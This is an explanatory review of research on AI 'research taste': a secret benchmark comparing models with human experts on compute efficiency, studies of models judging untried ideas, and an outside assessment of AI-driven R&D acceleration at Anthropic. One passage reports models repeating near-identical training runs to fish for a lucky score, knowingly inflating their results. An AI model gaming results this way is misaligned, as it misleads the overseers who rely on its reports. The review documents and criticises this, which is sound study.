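The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn wrote from scratch and keep secret so that no model can train on them. The tasks include selecting training data, training small language models, predicting what people prefer and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn could publish the problem of choosing text in nine languages as an example because they left it out of the benchmark.

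The person or model being tested is the Researcher, who designs the experiments. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. The Researcher then sees a score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second, hidden set, so a change that helps only on the visible data doesn't improve the final result.

The 40-hour budget counts only the time when the chip is busy. The Researcher can read and think between experiments without using up the budget, but the whole attempt can last at most 120 hours. Only one experiment can run at a time, so the Researcher can use each result to choose the next experiment.

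For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 people who had research experience in the subject of their task and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

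Each model made six attempts at each task, and its score is the average over all of them. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because their average attempt is compared with the best human one. But with only about three experts per task, one unusually good or bad recruit could change the human baseline a lot.

### From scores to hours

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the best expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. This means the model gets the same result in half the time on the same chip, not in the same time on half as many chips.

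Two attempts rarely end at the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one. Suppose the expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours, while the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier is 2, and the model's progress beyond 1.0 doesn't count. If the model finishes below the expert, the multiplier depends on how quickly the expert reached the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the expert needed only about 7% of the 40 hours, or just under three hours, to match o1's final score.

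This method doesn't work for models far from the human level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first attempt gets the same multiplier, and the multiplier doesn't reflect how far ahead of the expert a model finishes. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest in age of three references (GPT-4, the human experts and Claude Opus 5.0) and multiply the efficiency ratios. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.5 times as efficient as the experts, the new model's multiplier is 3.

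Chaining the ratios requires the extra assumption that one reference is better than another by the same factor at every score. The trend over time hardly depends on this assumption. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared every model directly with the experts instead, the estimated doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3 months.

The paper also reports a simpler measure, the performance multiplier, which is the final score regardless of how much compute it took. On this scale, a weak starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

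### What the models achieved

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. These are some of the results:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
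| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's results often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The intervals for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure, because a different choice of tasks would tend to shift all the models in the same direction.

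An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI might do considerably better if it could spend as much as the people did. But the multiplier of 2.3 measures only the saving in experimental compute, which leaves out most of what the AI did spend. Forty hours on the chip cost $100 at their price of $2.50 an hour, so nearly two-thirds of the $282 went on running language models, which also takes chips.

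Between 2023 and December 2025, the multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, about nine months later, the multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30, just over three doublings.

A single steady trend would produce such a clear break less than once in a thousand times. When Jaffe and Sherburn left out the two newest models, a significant break remained in 82% of their resampled datasets. This is good evidence that something changed, but the faster trend is based on eleven models and less than a year of data, which is a short record for projecting several years ahead.

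On the practical reading of "necessary", compute can't make up for poor taste, and the weaker models give some evidence on whether that is true. GPT-5's multiplier of 0.12 applies at its own final score, which was only about half the expert's, so it doesn't show that about eight times the compute would have been enough to match the expert. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 mostly spent their time adjusting the settings of their first working solution. A stalled attempt might not reach the expert's score even with ten times as many hours, though starting again with a different idea could.

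### Why final scores show no acceleration

The performance multiplier, which is based on final scores, has grown more steadily. It has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant break in the trend. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 it rose by only 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier nearly tripled.

Both trends can hold because the score on a fixed problem usually rises quickly at first and then levels off. Suppose the best expert reaches 0.25 after 3 hours, 0.5 after 5, 0.9 after 15 and 1.0 after 40. Raising a model's final score from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the score but increases the compute multiplier by two-thirds, from 3/40 (0.075) to 5/40 (0.125). Raising the final score from 0.9 to 1.0 improves it by 11% but increases the multiplier 2.7-fold, from 15/40 (0.375) to 1, if the model takes all 40 hours to reach 1.0.

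So steady progress in final scores, when measured in hours, looks slow while models are weak and fast once they approach the experts. Some of the break in December 2025 may come from the shape of these curves rather than from a sudden gain in ability. Consistent with this, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the recent doubling time got longer when they counted only the early part of each attempt, where scores are still climbing steeply. When they counted 10 hours or more, though, it stayed within the original margin of error.

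Which trend matters more depends on what a laboratory wants. If it mainly wants to reach the same results with less compute, the compute multiplier is the right measure. Growth models also need taste measured in that unit, and the recalculated forecast with an 88% chance of a taste-only singularity uses this faster trend. Anyone who expects AI to get far better results than people from the same 40 hours can rely only on the slower trend, and so far the best models finish about 10 to 15% ahead of people.

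### Working habits

The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, twice as many as Opus 5.5. They usually changed one thing at a time and stopped about five experiments early. Fable 5.1 tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped an experiment early unless the code had a bug.

Models were also worse at telling a real improvement from luck. Two training runs with identical settings give slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. For example, if repeated runs differ by 0.01, a 0.005 gain in one run is very weak evidence of a real improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

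This is a basic part of experimental taste, yet the model matched the experts while neglecting it. One likely reason is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks whose scores contain little noise, so the mistake does less harm there than it would elsewhere.

It did more harm in a larger test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 chip-hours each, 75 times the budget in *TasteVal*, to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Its method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

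Sol's gain was 15% of the human method's after Owen and Bye adjusted for how much its technique slowed training, and Sol seems to have achieved it by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and the transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a problem of honesty as well as taste, and people had to check every result by hand.

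Poor choice of ideas only partly explains these failures. Newer models that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper still fell short of its score, so even a known idea was difficult to implement. One paper is also a narrow basis for judging whether AI can invent methods.

### New ideas and new combinations

Jaffe and Sherburn checked for invention by having an AI system with web access sort 540 of the models' solutions into four classes. In the multilingual task, trying several learning rates would count as "tuned", combining a published spam filter with a published way of balancing languages as "composed", and changing how the filter works as "modified". A solution could count as "invented" only if it had at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature, and none qualified. The same check on about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient attempts, including failed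 ones, also found nothing invented.

Most solutions with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, while most of those above it were composed. Of the experts' solutions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the best models have become more like the experts in how they use existing ideas. Models before GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely produced modified solutions.

On these tasks, choosing and combining known methods well was enough to beat experienced researchers. This fits Clark's view that AI research rarely needs original ideas. But the three-month trend may not last if the gains from known methods run out, as they do in the apple-picking model.

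### Changing the conditions

Splitting the work between two agents might hold a model back, since a Researcher that never sees the code could miss useful clues. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do the whole job alone and got a multiplier of 0.80, compared with 0.84 with the split. That difference is far too small to mean anything, so the split doesn't seem to hide much of the model's taste. The single agent completed roughly three times as many training runs and cost about half as much, but it was slightly more likely to act on noise in the visible score.

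More thinking appeared to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at the maximum. In another version, the model could not idle between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens of thought and output or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and reading more widely. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so this last gain could be due to chance.

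If the effect is real, a laboratory can replace some experiments with more thinking. That would weaken the argument that scarce experimental compute limits progress, as long as the laboratory has spare chips for the thinking. It wouldn't show that taste is unnecessary, because the extra thinking helps by improving the choice of experiments.

Good predictions can also save compute by making some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from four tasks and asked models to predict each experiment's score from its description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. They divided each error by how much scores in that attempt had typically changed from one experiment to the next. If scores usually changed by 0.02 and a prediction was off by 0.01, the scaled error was 0.5.

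Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. No predictor could get below about 0.21, because repeating an experiment changes its score by that much. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Their error has fallen slowly, by about 0.05 a year, and on the current trend they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Better prediction therefore probably explains little of the sudden rise in the compute multiplier. Greenblatt proposes training AI on tens of thousands of experimental results to improve this skill, which could close roughly the remaining half of the gap.

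The most important variation removed the visible score. Researchers at a leading laboratory don't have a quick and accurate measure of success either. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and took away the data the models would normally use to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

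Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, but those results often predicted the real score poorly. Building a good substitute for a missing score takes taste, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at it.

Neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score while they worked, so the test can't show whether people would have done any better than the models without it. If the multiplier does halve, the loss equals three months of progress at the recent rate. Both models lost a similar proportion, so there is no sign that taste improves more slowly on problems without a clear score, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

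### What eight small tasks leave out

*TasteVal* runs its experiments on a single H100, which is tiny compared with the clusters on which laboratories test serious ideas. Little is lost when an experiment fails, and scoring typically takes under ten minutes. A researcher deciding whether to commit a thousand chips for a month gets far less practice at that decision, and has to guess whether a result from a small model will hold at full size. The benchmark doesn't test that kind of guess. Large projects also run many experiments in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage there may be growing even faster.

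Keeping the tasks secret protects the benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well the tasks represent AI research and whether they are as hard to cheat on as claimed. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every attempt, confirmed its findings by hand, and found no cheating in the final submissions of the four strongest models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, whose forecasts depend on taste, helped design the evaluation. Their involvement made the measure more useful for forecasting, but it is also a reason to want a second benchmark from people with no forecast to test.

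The trend could also speed up. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that taste may so far have improved as a by-product of general ability. If so, laboratories could make faster gains by training for it directly.

The largest omission is problem selection. Jaffe and Sherburn made sure a person could make good progress on each of the eight problems within 40 hours. That removes the most wasteful mistake, which is spending months on a question that leads nowhere. An AI system could score 2.3 here and still be a poor judge of what a laboratory should work on next year.

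Evidence from political science suggests that an AI can have one of these abilities without the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI with the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political science has different standards from AI research, and a good question is harder to define than a low prediction error. But a similar gap in AI research would be a reason to doubt the 88% estimate.

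## Measuring taste by judging ideas before they are tried

Each attempt in *TasteVal* can take days, and its designers choose the problems. Asking a model which of two research ideas is better takes minutes, and the ideas can differ in the problem as well as the method. But it is hard to decide which answer is right. Researchers have judged answers by experimental results, later citations and papers, and the opinions of experienced colleagues. A model may have good taste by one of these standards and poor taste by another.

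### Ideas with a known result

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a paper had compared, such as two ways of jailbreaking a language model (getting it to ignore its safety training). The task is to read a description of each method, without any results, and predict which did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it look up papers from before June 2024. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was published after that date.

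The trained system picked the winner in 77% of pairs. Wen and colleagues also asked 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 pairs from their own field, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Counting only the best specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27, so the system leads by only two pairs. The specialists also spent only about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than they would spend choosing a real project. Still, the result suggests that experienced people are poor at this task.

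Published papers are a biased sample, because researchers tend to publish the methods that worked. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects. Each pair compared a new way of prompting a language model with an existing method, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each new idea. The system picked the better method in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Its strength also depends on how often the new ideas won, because if the existing method won 21 times, always picking it would have scored just as well.

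The system could also be relying on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. Wen and colleagues then had a language model suggest 289 features that might distinguish winners from losers, such as being more specialised. Accuracy averaged 81% when a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. The system seems to use such clues a little, but it must also be using something else.

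Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that much smaller models can learn the task too. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and used them to train models with 8 billion parameters. Their best model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no special training. In both studies, a model sees each pair in both orders and is marked correct only if it picks the winner both times. Guessing each answer at random would therefore score 25% rather than the usual 50%.

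The small models did much worse outside language processing. On 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, none scored above 49%, though GPT-5 scored only 46%. Much of what the small models had learned was probably specific to one field, as human taste often is.

The models also explained their choices poorly. One version gradually shortened its reasoning until it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Another stopped giving reasons. Wen and colleagues had a similar problem. GPT-4.1 reached 77% when they trained it on answers alone, but only 48% when they included its own reasoning. A laboratory could use such a model to filter ideas without learning why some are better.

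A filter like this would save some experimental compute. Suppose a laboratory has 100 pairs of ideas and can test only one idea from each pair. If it chooses at random, it tests the better idea about 50 times. With a predictor that is right 64% of the time, it tests the better idea about 64 times, a gain of 28%, and with 77% accuracy the gain is 54%. These gains are useful but much smaller than the gains from taste that forecasters have in mind. Ranking larger sets of ideas might save more.

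Experimental results are the most objective of the standards, but predicting them takes experimental taste and hardly any problem selection, because someone has already chosen the goal and the benchmarks. The idea more likely to win may also be the less valuable one to test. Suppose one idea has a 90% chance of making training 1% faster and another has a 10% chance of making it 50% faster. The first will usually win, but the second has more than five times the expected speedup.

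### Citations and later papers

A citation shows that another researcher found a paper worth mentioning, so citation counts reflect the choice of problem as well as the method. In TastyBench, Mahajan and colleagues ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all about training language models to reason, by how quickly each gained citations over its first 15 months. They then had models choose between pairs of these ideas, described without their results.

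Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at recovering the ranking. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but were reluctant to say that their taste was worse than people's. They consider the speed at which a paper gains citations a flawed measure, but chose it because it requires no experts and tends to favour improvements that many other projects can use quickly.

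Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, were more optimistic. They drew 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model to pick the more cited paper raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without that training.

The two studies gave their models different information. Tong and colleagues supplied titles and abstracts. Abstracts usually report how well the work turned out, and a model that knows the results is no longer judging an untried idea. Mahajan and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro read whole introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, and its ranking then had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match.

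The model that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also predicted which of two conference submissions had received higher review scores (88.5% accuracy) and which of two papers had attracted more attention online (86.3%). They take this as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value. It may equally have learned what makes a paper popular, since online attention is a poor measure of scientific value. Famous names and fashionable topics do not fully explain the model's accuracy, because training still improved it by 8 to 12 points when both papers had a link to the same researcher or covered similar topics.

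Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train another model to propose ideas. The model wrote several follow-ups to a paper, the judge compared each with all the others, and training rewarded the ideas that won most often. A panel of three language models preferred the model's ideas after this training to its ideas before it about 80% of the time, but nobody carried out any of the ideas.

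That is a serious weakness, because language models may be poor judges of ideas. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) had a model write 200 research ideas using papers from before June 2023, then compared them with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored well if it closely matched a paper that was highly cited or had appeared at a leading conference. The half written by a version that could search the earlier literature scored 2.5 times as high as the rest, but a language model judge rated the two groups almost equally. Among the ideas written with a literature search, those the judge rated as more novel or more important tended to score lower, with correlations of −0.29 and −0.22.

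One explanation is that language models reward grand but vague proposals. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposal for a game-theoretic framework for AI alignment, which matched no later paper. Another explanation is that the most original ideas matched nothing because nobody had pursued them. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity, and his scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations. His model's training data also ran until December 2023, six months after the cutoff, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin, but the training data would have to end before the cutoff to rule this out. The problem affects the comparison between the two groups of ideas less, because both came from the same model.

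*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of forecasts. Its more than 30,000 questions require models to predict citations, conference awards, professors' next research topics and benchmark scores, using only a frozen set of earlier evidence. Ye and colleagues call these outcomes imperfect proxies for the quality of an idea. On awards, the best of 11 models put 34% of new papers in the correct category out of four, compared with 25% for random guessing. Poor judgement does not explain all of the low scores, because in a sample of 1,759 runs across the benchmark, 29% ended before the model gave an answer.

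### Matching a whole field

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared AI's ideas with those of entire research communities. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature in four areas of AI up to the end of 2025. They then measured how closely the proposals resembled papers from 2026 and, for comparison, how closely those papers resembled one another.

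The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. They often addressed the same problems as human papers, but rarely with the same approach or research plan. For example, one human paper adapts a model to a changing environment by updating small additions to its network. An AI proposal for the same problem leaves the network unchanged and has it look up past observations. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did little to close the gap.

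AI thus seems strong at choosing problems and weak in experimental taste, the reverse of what Hall and Myers found in political science. But the comparison puts AI at a disadvantage, because a published paper describes the approach that worked in experiments, often after several others had failed, while a proposal describes something nobody has tried. The researchers who wrote the 2026 papers could also read one another's work during the year. Some of the gap in approaches may therefore come from AI's lack of experience with the particular problem.

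A high matching score does not guarantee good ideas. Zhong and colleagues also tested whether resembling human research is a good sign by having eleven reviewers rate 192 papers and proposals without knowing which were which. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, matched the most human ideas, but its proposals received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer, and its proposals received 46.9, close to the 49.5 for human papers.

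Within the whole sample, though, proposals unlike any human paper seemed weaker. Reviewers rated their chance of success 26 points below that of comparable human papers, while the gap was 15 points for proposals that resembled one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unusual proposals were mostly poor directions rather than missed opportunities. That may be right, but the reviewers labelled 86% of AI proposals as AI-written, which could have lowered their ratings. They were also predicting success rather than observing it, and the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study were bad at such predictions.

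### The opinions of experienced researchers

Some research has no benchmark to measure it and may matter long before anyone cites it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) therefore used expert opinion to judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

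To test whether the scores were meaningful, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. It was 59% among strongly confident judgements made before discussion, and 49% among all judgements made after it.

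The discussions show why people had disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know about relevant earlier work, mistakes that talking can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, which an experiment might settle. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and it is much less clear that either of them was wrong.

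The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time. But one person supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and the estimate could have been from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the team kept when trimming the set. The filtering also removed the close decisions, which make up much of the work of choosing projects.

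Claude Fable 5 did best of 19 models, scoring 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would still have scored close to 60% on average, so the top score is weak evidence of any ability. The improvement with effort is somewhat better evidence, because Fable 5 also improved, from 46% to 58%, when it had to score each proposal separately. But both improvements were measured on the same 92 pairs.

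The models also made a mistake that has little to do with taste. They often judged a proposal by how well it answered its research question, even though Baig and colleagues had told them to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question.

### How high a score can mean something

No judge should expect to score 100% on labels that experts themselves disagree about. To estimate the limit, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher independently identifies it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

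agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives the accuracy of a single researcher. A perfect judge could expect to score no higher than *p*, because it would match the labels only when the labels were right.

| Agreement between researchers | Accuracy of each researcher | Expected score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% |

Another researcher would therefore score roughly 77% on the final benchmark, and better taste could raise a score to about 87% at most. A model that scored 95% would probably also have learned the labellers' habits and mistakes. The same calculation suggests that Fable 5, which scored 60%, chooses the better proposal about 64% of the time, with a margin of error of more than ten points either way.

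These limits depend on the assumptions. The labels come from confident researchers and the checks come from everyone, so the labels may be more accurate than 87%, which would raise the limit. If researchers share the same mistaken beliefs, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would produce, and the true limit on good judgement would be lower. Where the disagreement is about values, there may be no single better proposal.

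Agreement can also look higher than it is when each person is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Wen and colleagues report that each specialist agreed with the majority of their group of five 75% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The specialists were close to guessing, which fits their score of 22 out of 45.

Even strong agreement among experts might not predict which ideas will work. Zhong and colleagues mention studies in which people rated AI-written ideas above human ones, but the advantage shrank after researchers carried out the ideas. Baig and colleagues asked models which of two proposals was more novel, and the answers correlated with the safety researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. In Jiang's experiment, however, ideas that a model rated as more novel were less likely to match later successful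 papers. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the ideas came from different models and mostly different subjects. But a model trained to match the safety researchers' preferences might do worse on Jiang's test, and a model trained for Jiang's test might match those preferences less well.

In a small trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-generated proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the reviewers that AI had generated them. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. People had picked these two from 40 AI-generated proposals, so even the middling result was partly due to human taste.

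### Comparing a model with the researcher's next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test closer to everyday research. A model is given real research sessions and asked what it would do next, and its answer is compared with what the researcher did. The model has to decide in the middle of a project, when there are results to interpret, so the test mostly measures experimental taste.

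If the test uses only moments when the researcher went wrong, the model has a large advantage. Suppose a researcher makes 80 good decisions and 20 mistakes, and an equally skilled model also makes a good choice 80% of the time. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the researcher's, it will suggest something better in 16 of the 20 cases where the researcher went wrong, and so win 80% of the comparisons. A model that makes a good choice only half the time would still win 10 of the 20.

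The test also leaves out the mistakes the model would have made in other decisions. Over all 100 decisions, the worse model would make 50 mistakes and the researcher only 20. To find out which has better taste, Anthropic would have to pick moments at random and have people judge the two steps without knowing who proposed them or what happened next. Knowing the outcome could mislead the judges, because a sensible experiment can fail and a careless one can succeed.

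A comparison at bad moments is still useful. If a newer model does better than an older one on the same moments, it has probably improved at catching that kind of mistake. A researcher could also ask a model for a second opinion before every large experiment and ignore most of the answers, but this would help only if the researcher could recognise the good suggestions, which itself takes taste.

### Taste or fashion

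These signals are attractive for training because they are plentiful. But a model trained on them may learn what researchers currently like rather than what will work. The two overlap, since researchers often like a method because it works. People also learn taste partly by copying their supervisors. The difference between what researchers like and what will work matters when a field is wrong about something.

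Training on experimental results carries the least risk, because a method does not score higher for being popular. But a model can still do well by following trends, since newer methods usually beat older ones on the same benchmark. Most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained favoured newer ideas when the gap between two methods was large. Favouring newer ideas does not help a laboratory choose among its own untried ideas, because all of them are new. Wen and colleagues' test on unpublished ideas is closer to that situation, and accuracy there was 64% rather than 77%. Greenblatt's proposal to train on a laboratory's own experiments might work better, because those include failures that are never published.

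A model trained to predict citations learns partly to predict fashion. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. A judge trained on early counts would learn to pass over an idea like multi-query attention if the field were slow to see its value. Its predictions could also be self-fulfilling. If many laboratories used similar judges to choose projects, they would work on the same topics and cite one another, and those citations would seem to confirm the judges' predictions.

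Expert preferences are closer to what a laboratory wants, but they are scarce, and a model can get better at predicting them without getting better at judging research. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' past judgements, some models inferred which techniques each researcher favoured and chose accordingly. One model's stated reasons for its prediction included the fact that the researcher usually gave scores of 3.

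So training on results can probably teach some experimental taste, at least within one field. The evidence that citations or expert opinions can teach problem selection is much weaker, because none of these studies followed up on the problems a model preferred to see what results they produced. Researchers could test this directly by having a trained judge rank 50 research directions, funding a random selection from the top and bottom of the list, and comparing the results several years later, but the judge would be long out of date by then.

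## What AI laboratories' own records show

People still choose most of the research directions at AI companies, while AI does a growing share of the work of pursuing them, a division the supply reading allows. The companies' records can therefore show whether research speeds up while people still choose the directions. AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the results so far differ. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

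### A year that counted as two

The main evidence for a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

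The estimate rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. If that is the recent trend, the earlier one was about 15 points a year.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

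The scores may also include a one-time jump, because Anthropic began using Claude Mythos, a larger family of models, in early 2026. Such a jump could make a line drawn through the whole year look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a jump alone could explain the scores of public models but not those of the unreleased models that METR also saw. dprkay agrees, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, which would mean that progress has sped up by less than a factor of two.

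### How much came from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, which matches the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

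Progress has accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began rising faster around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, possibly because recent training has not focused on such conditions. Faster-rising scores may therefore partly reflect what companies train for. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd argues that AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump to Mythos.

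METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection was about experimental compute. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The central question about taste is whether choosing experiments is becoming a bottleneck, and the redacted analysis is probably more relevant to that than anything METR could publish.

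METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the pace roughly doubled while people were still involved in that work.

### A threshold at two

Anthropic's interests could bias its figures in either direction. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to make its technology look powerful. But it also has a reason to report a speedup of less than two times, because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the best sustained rate before AI helped much, provided AI is plausibly the cause.

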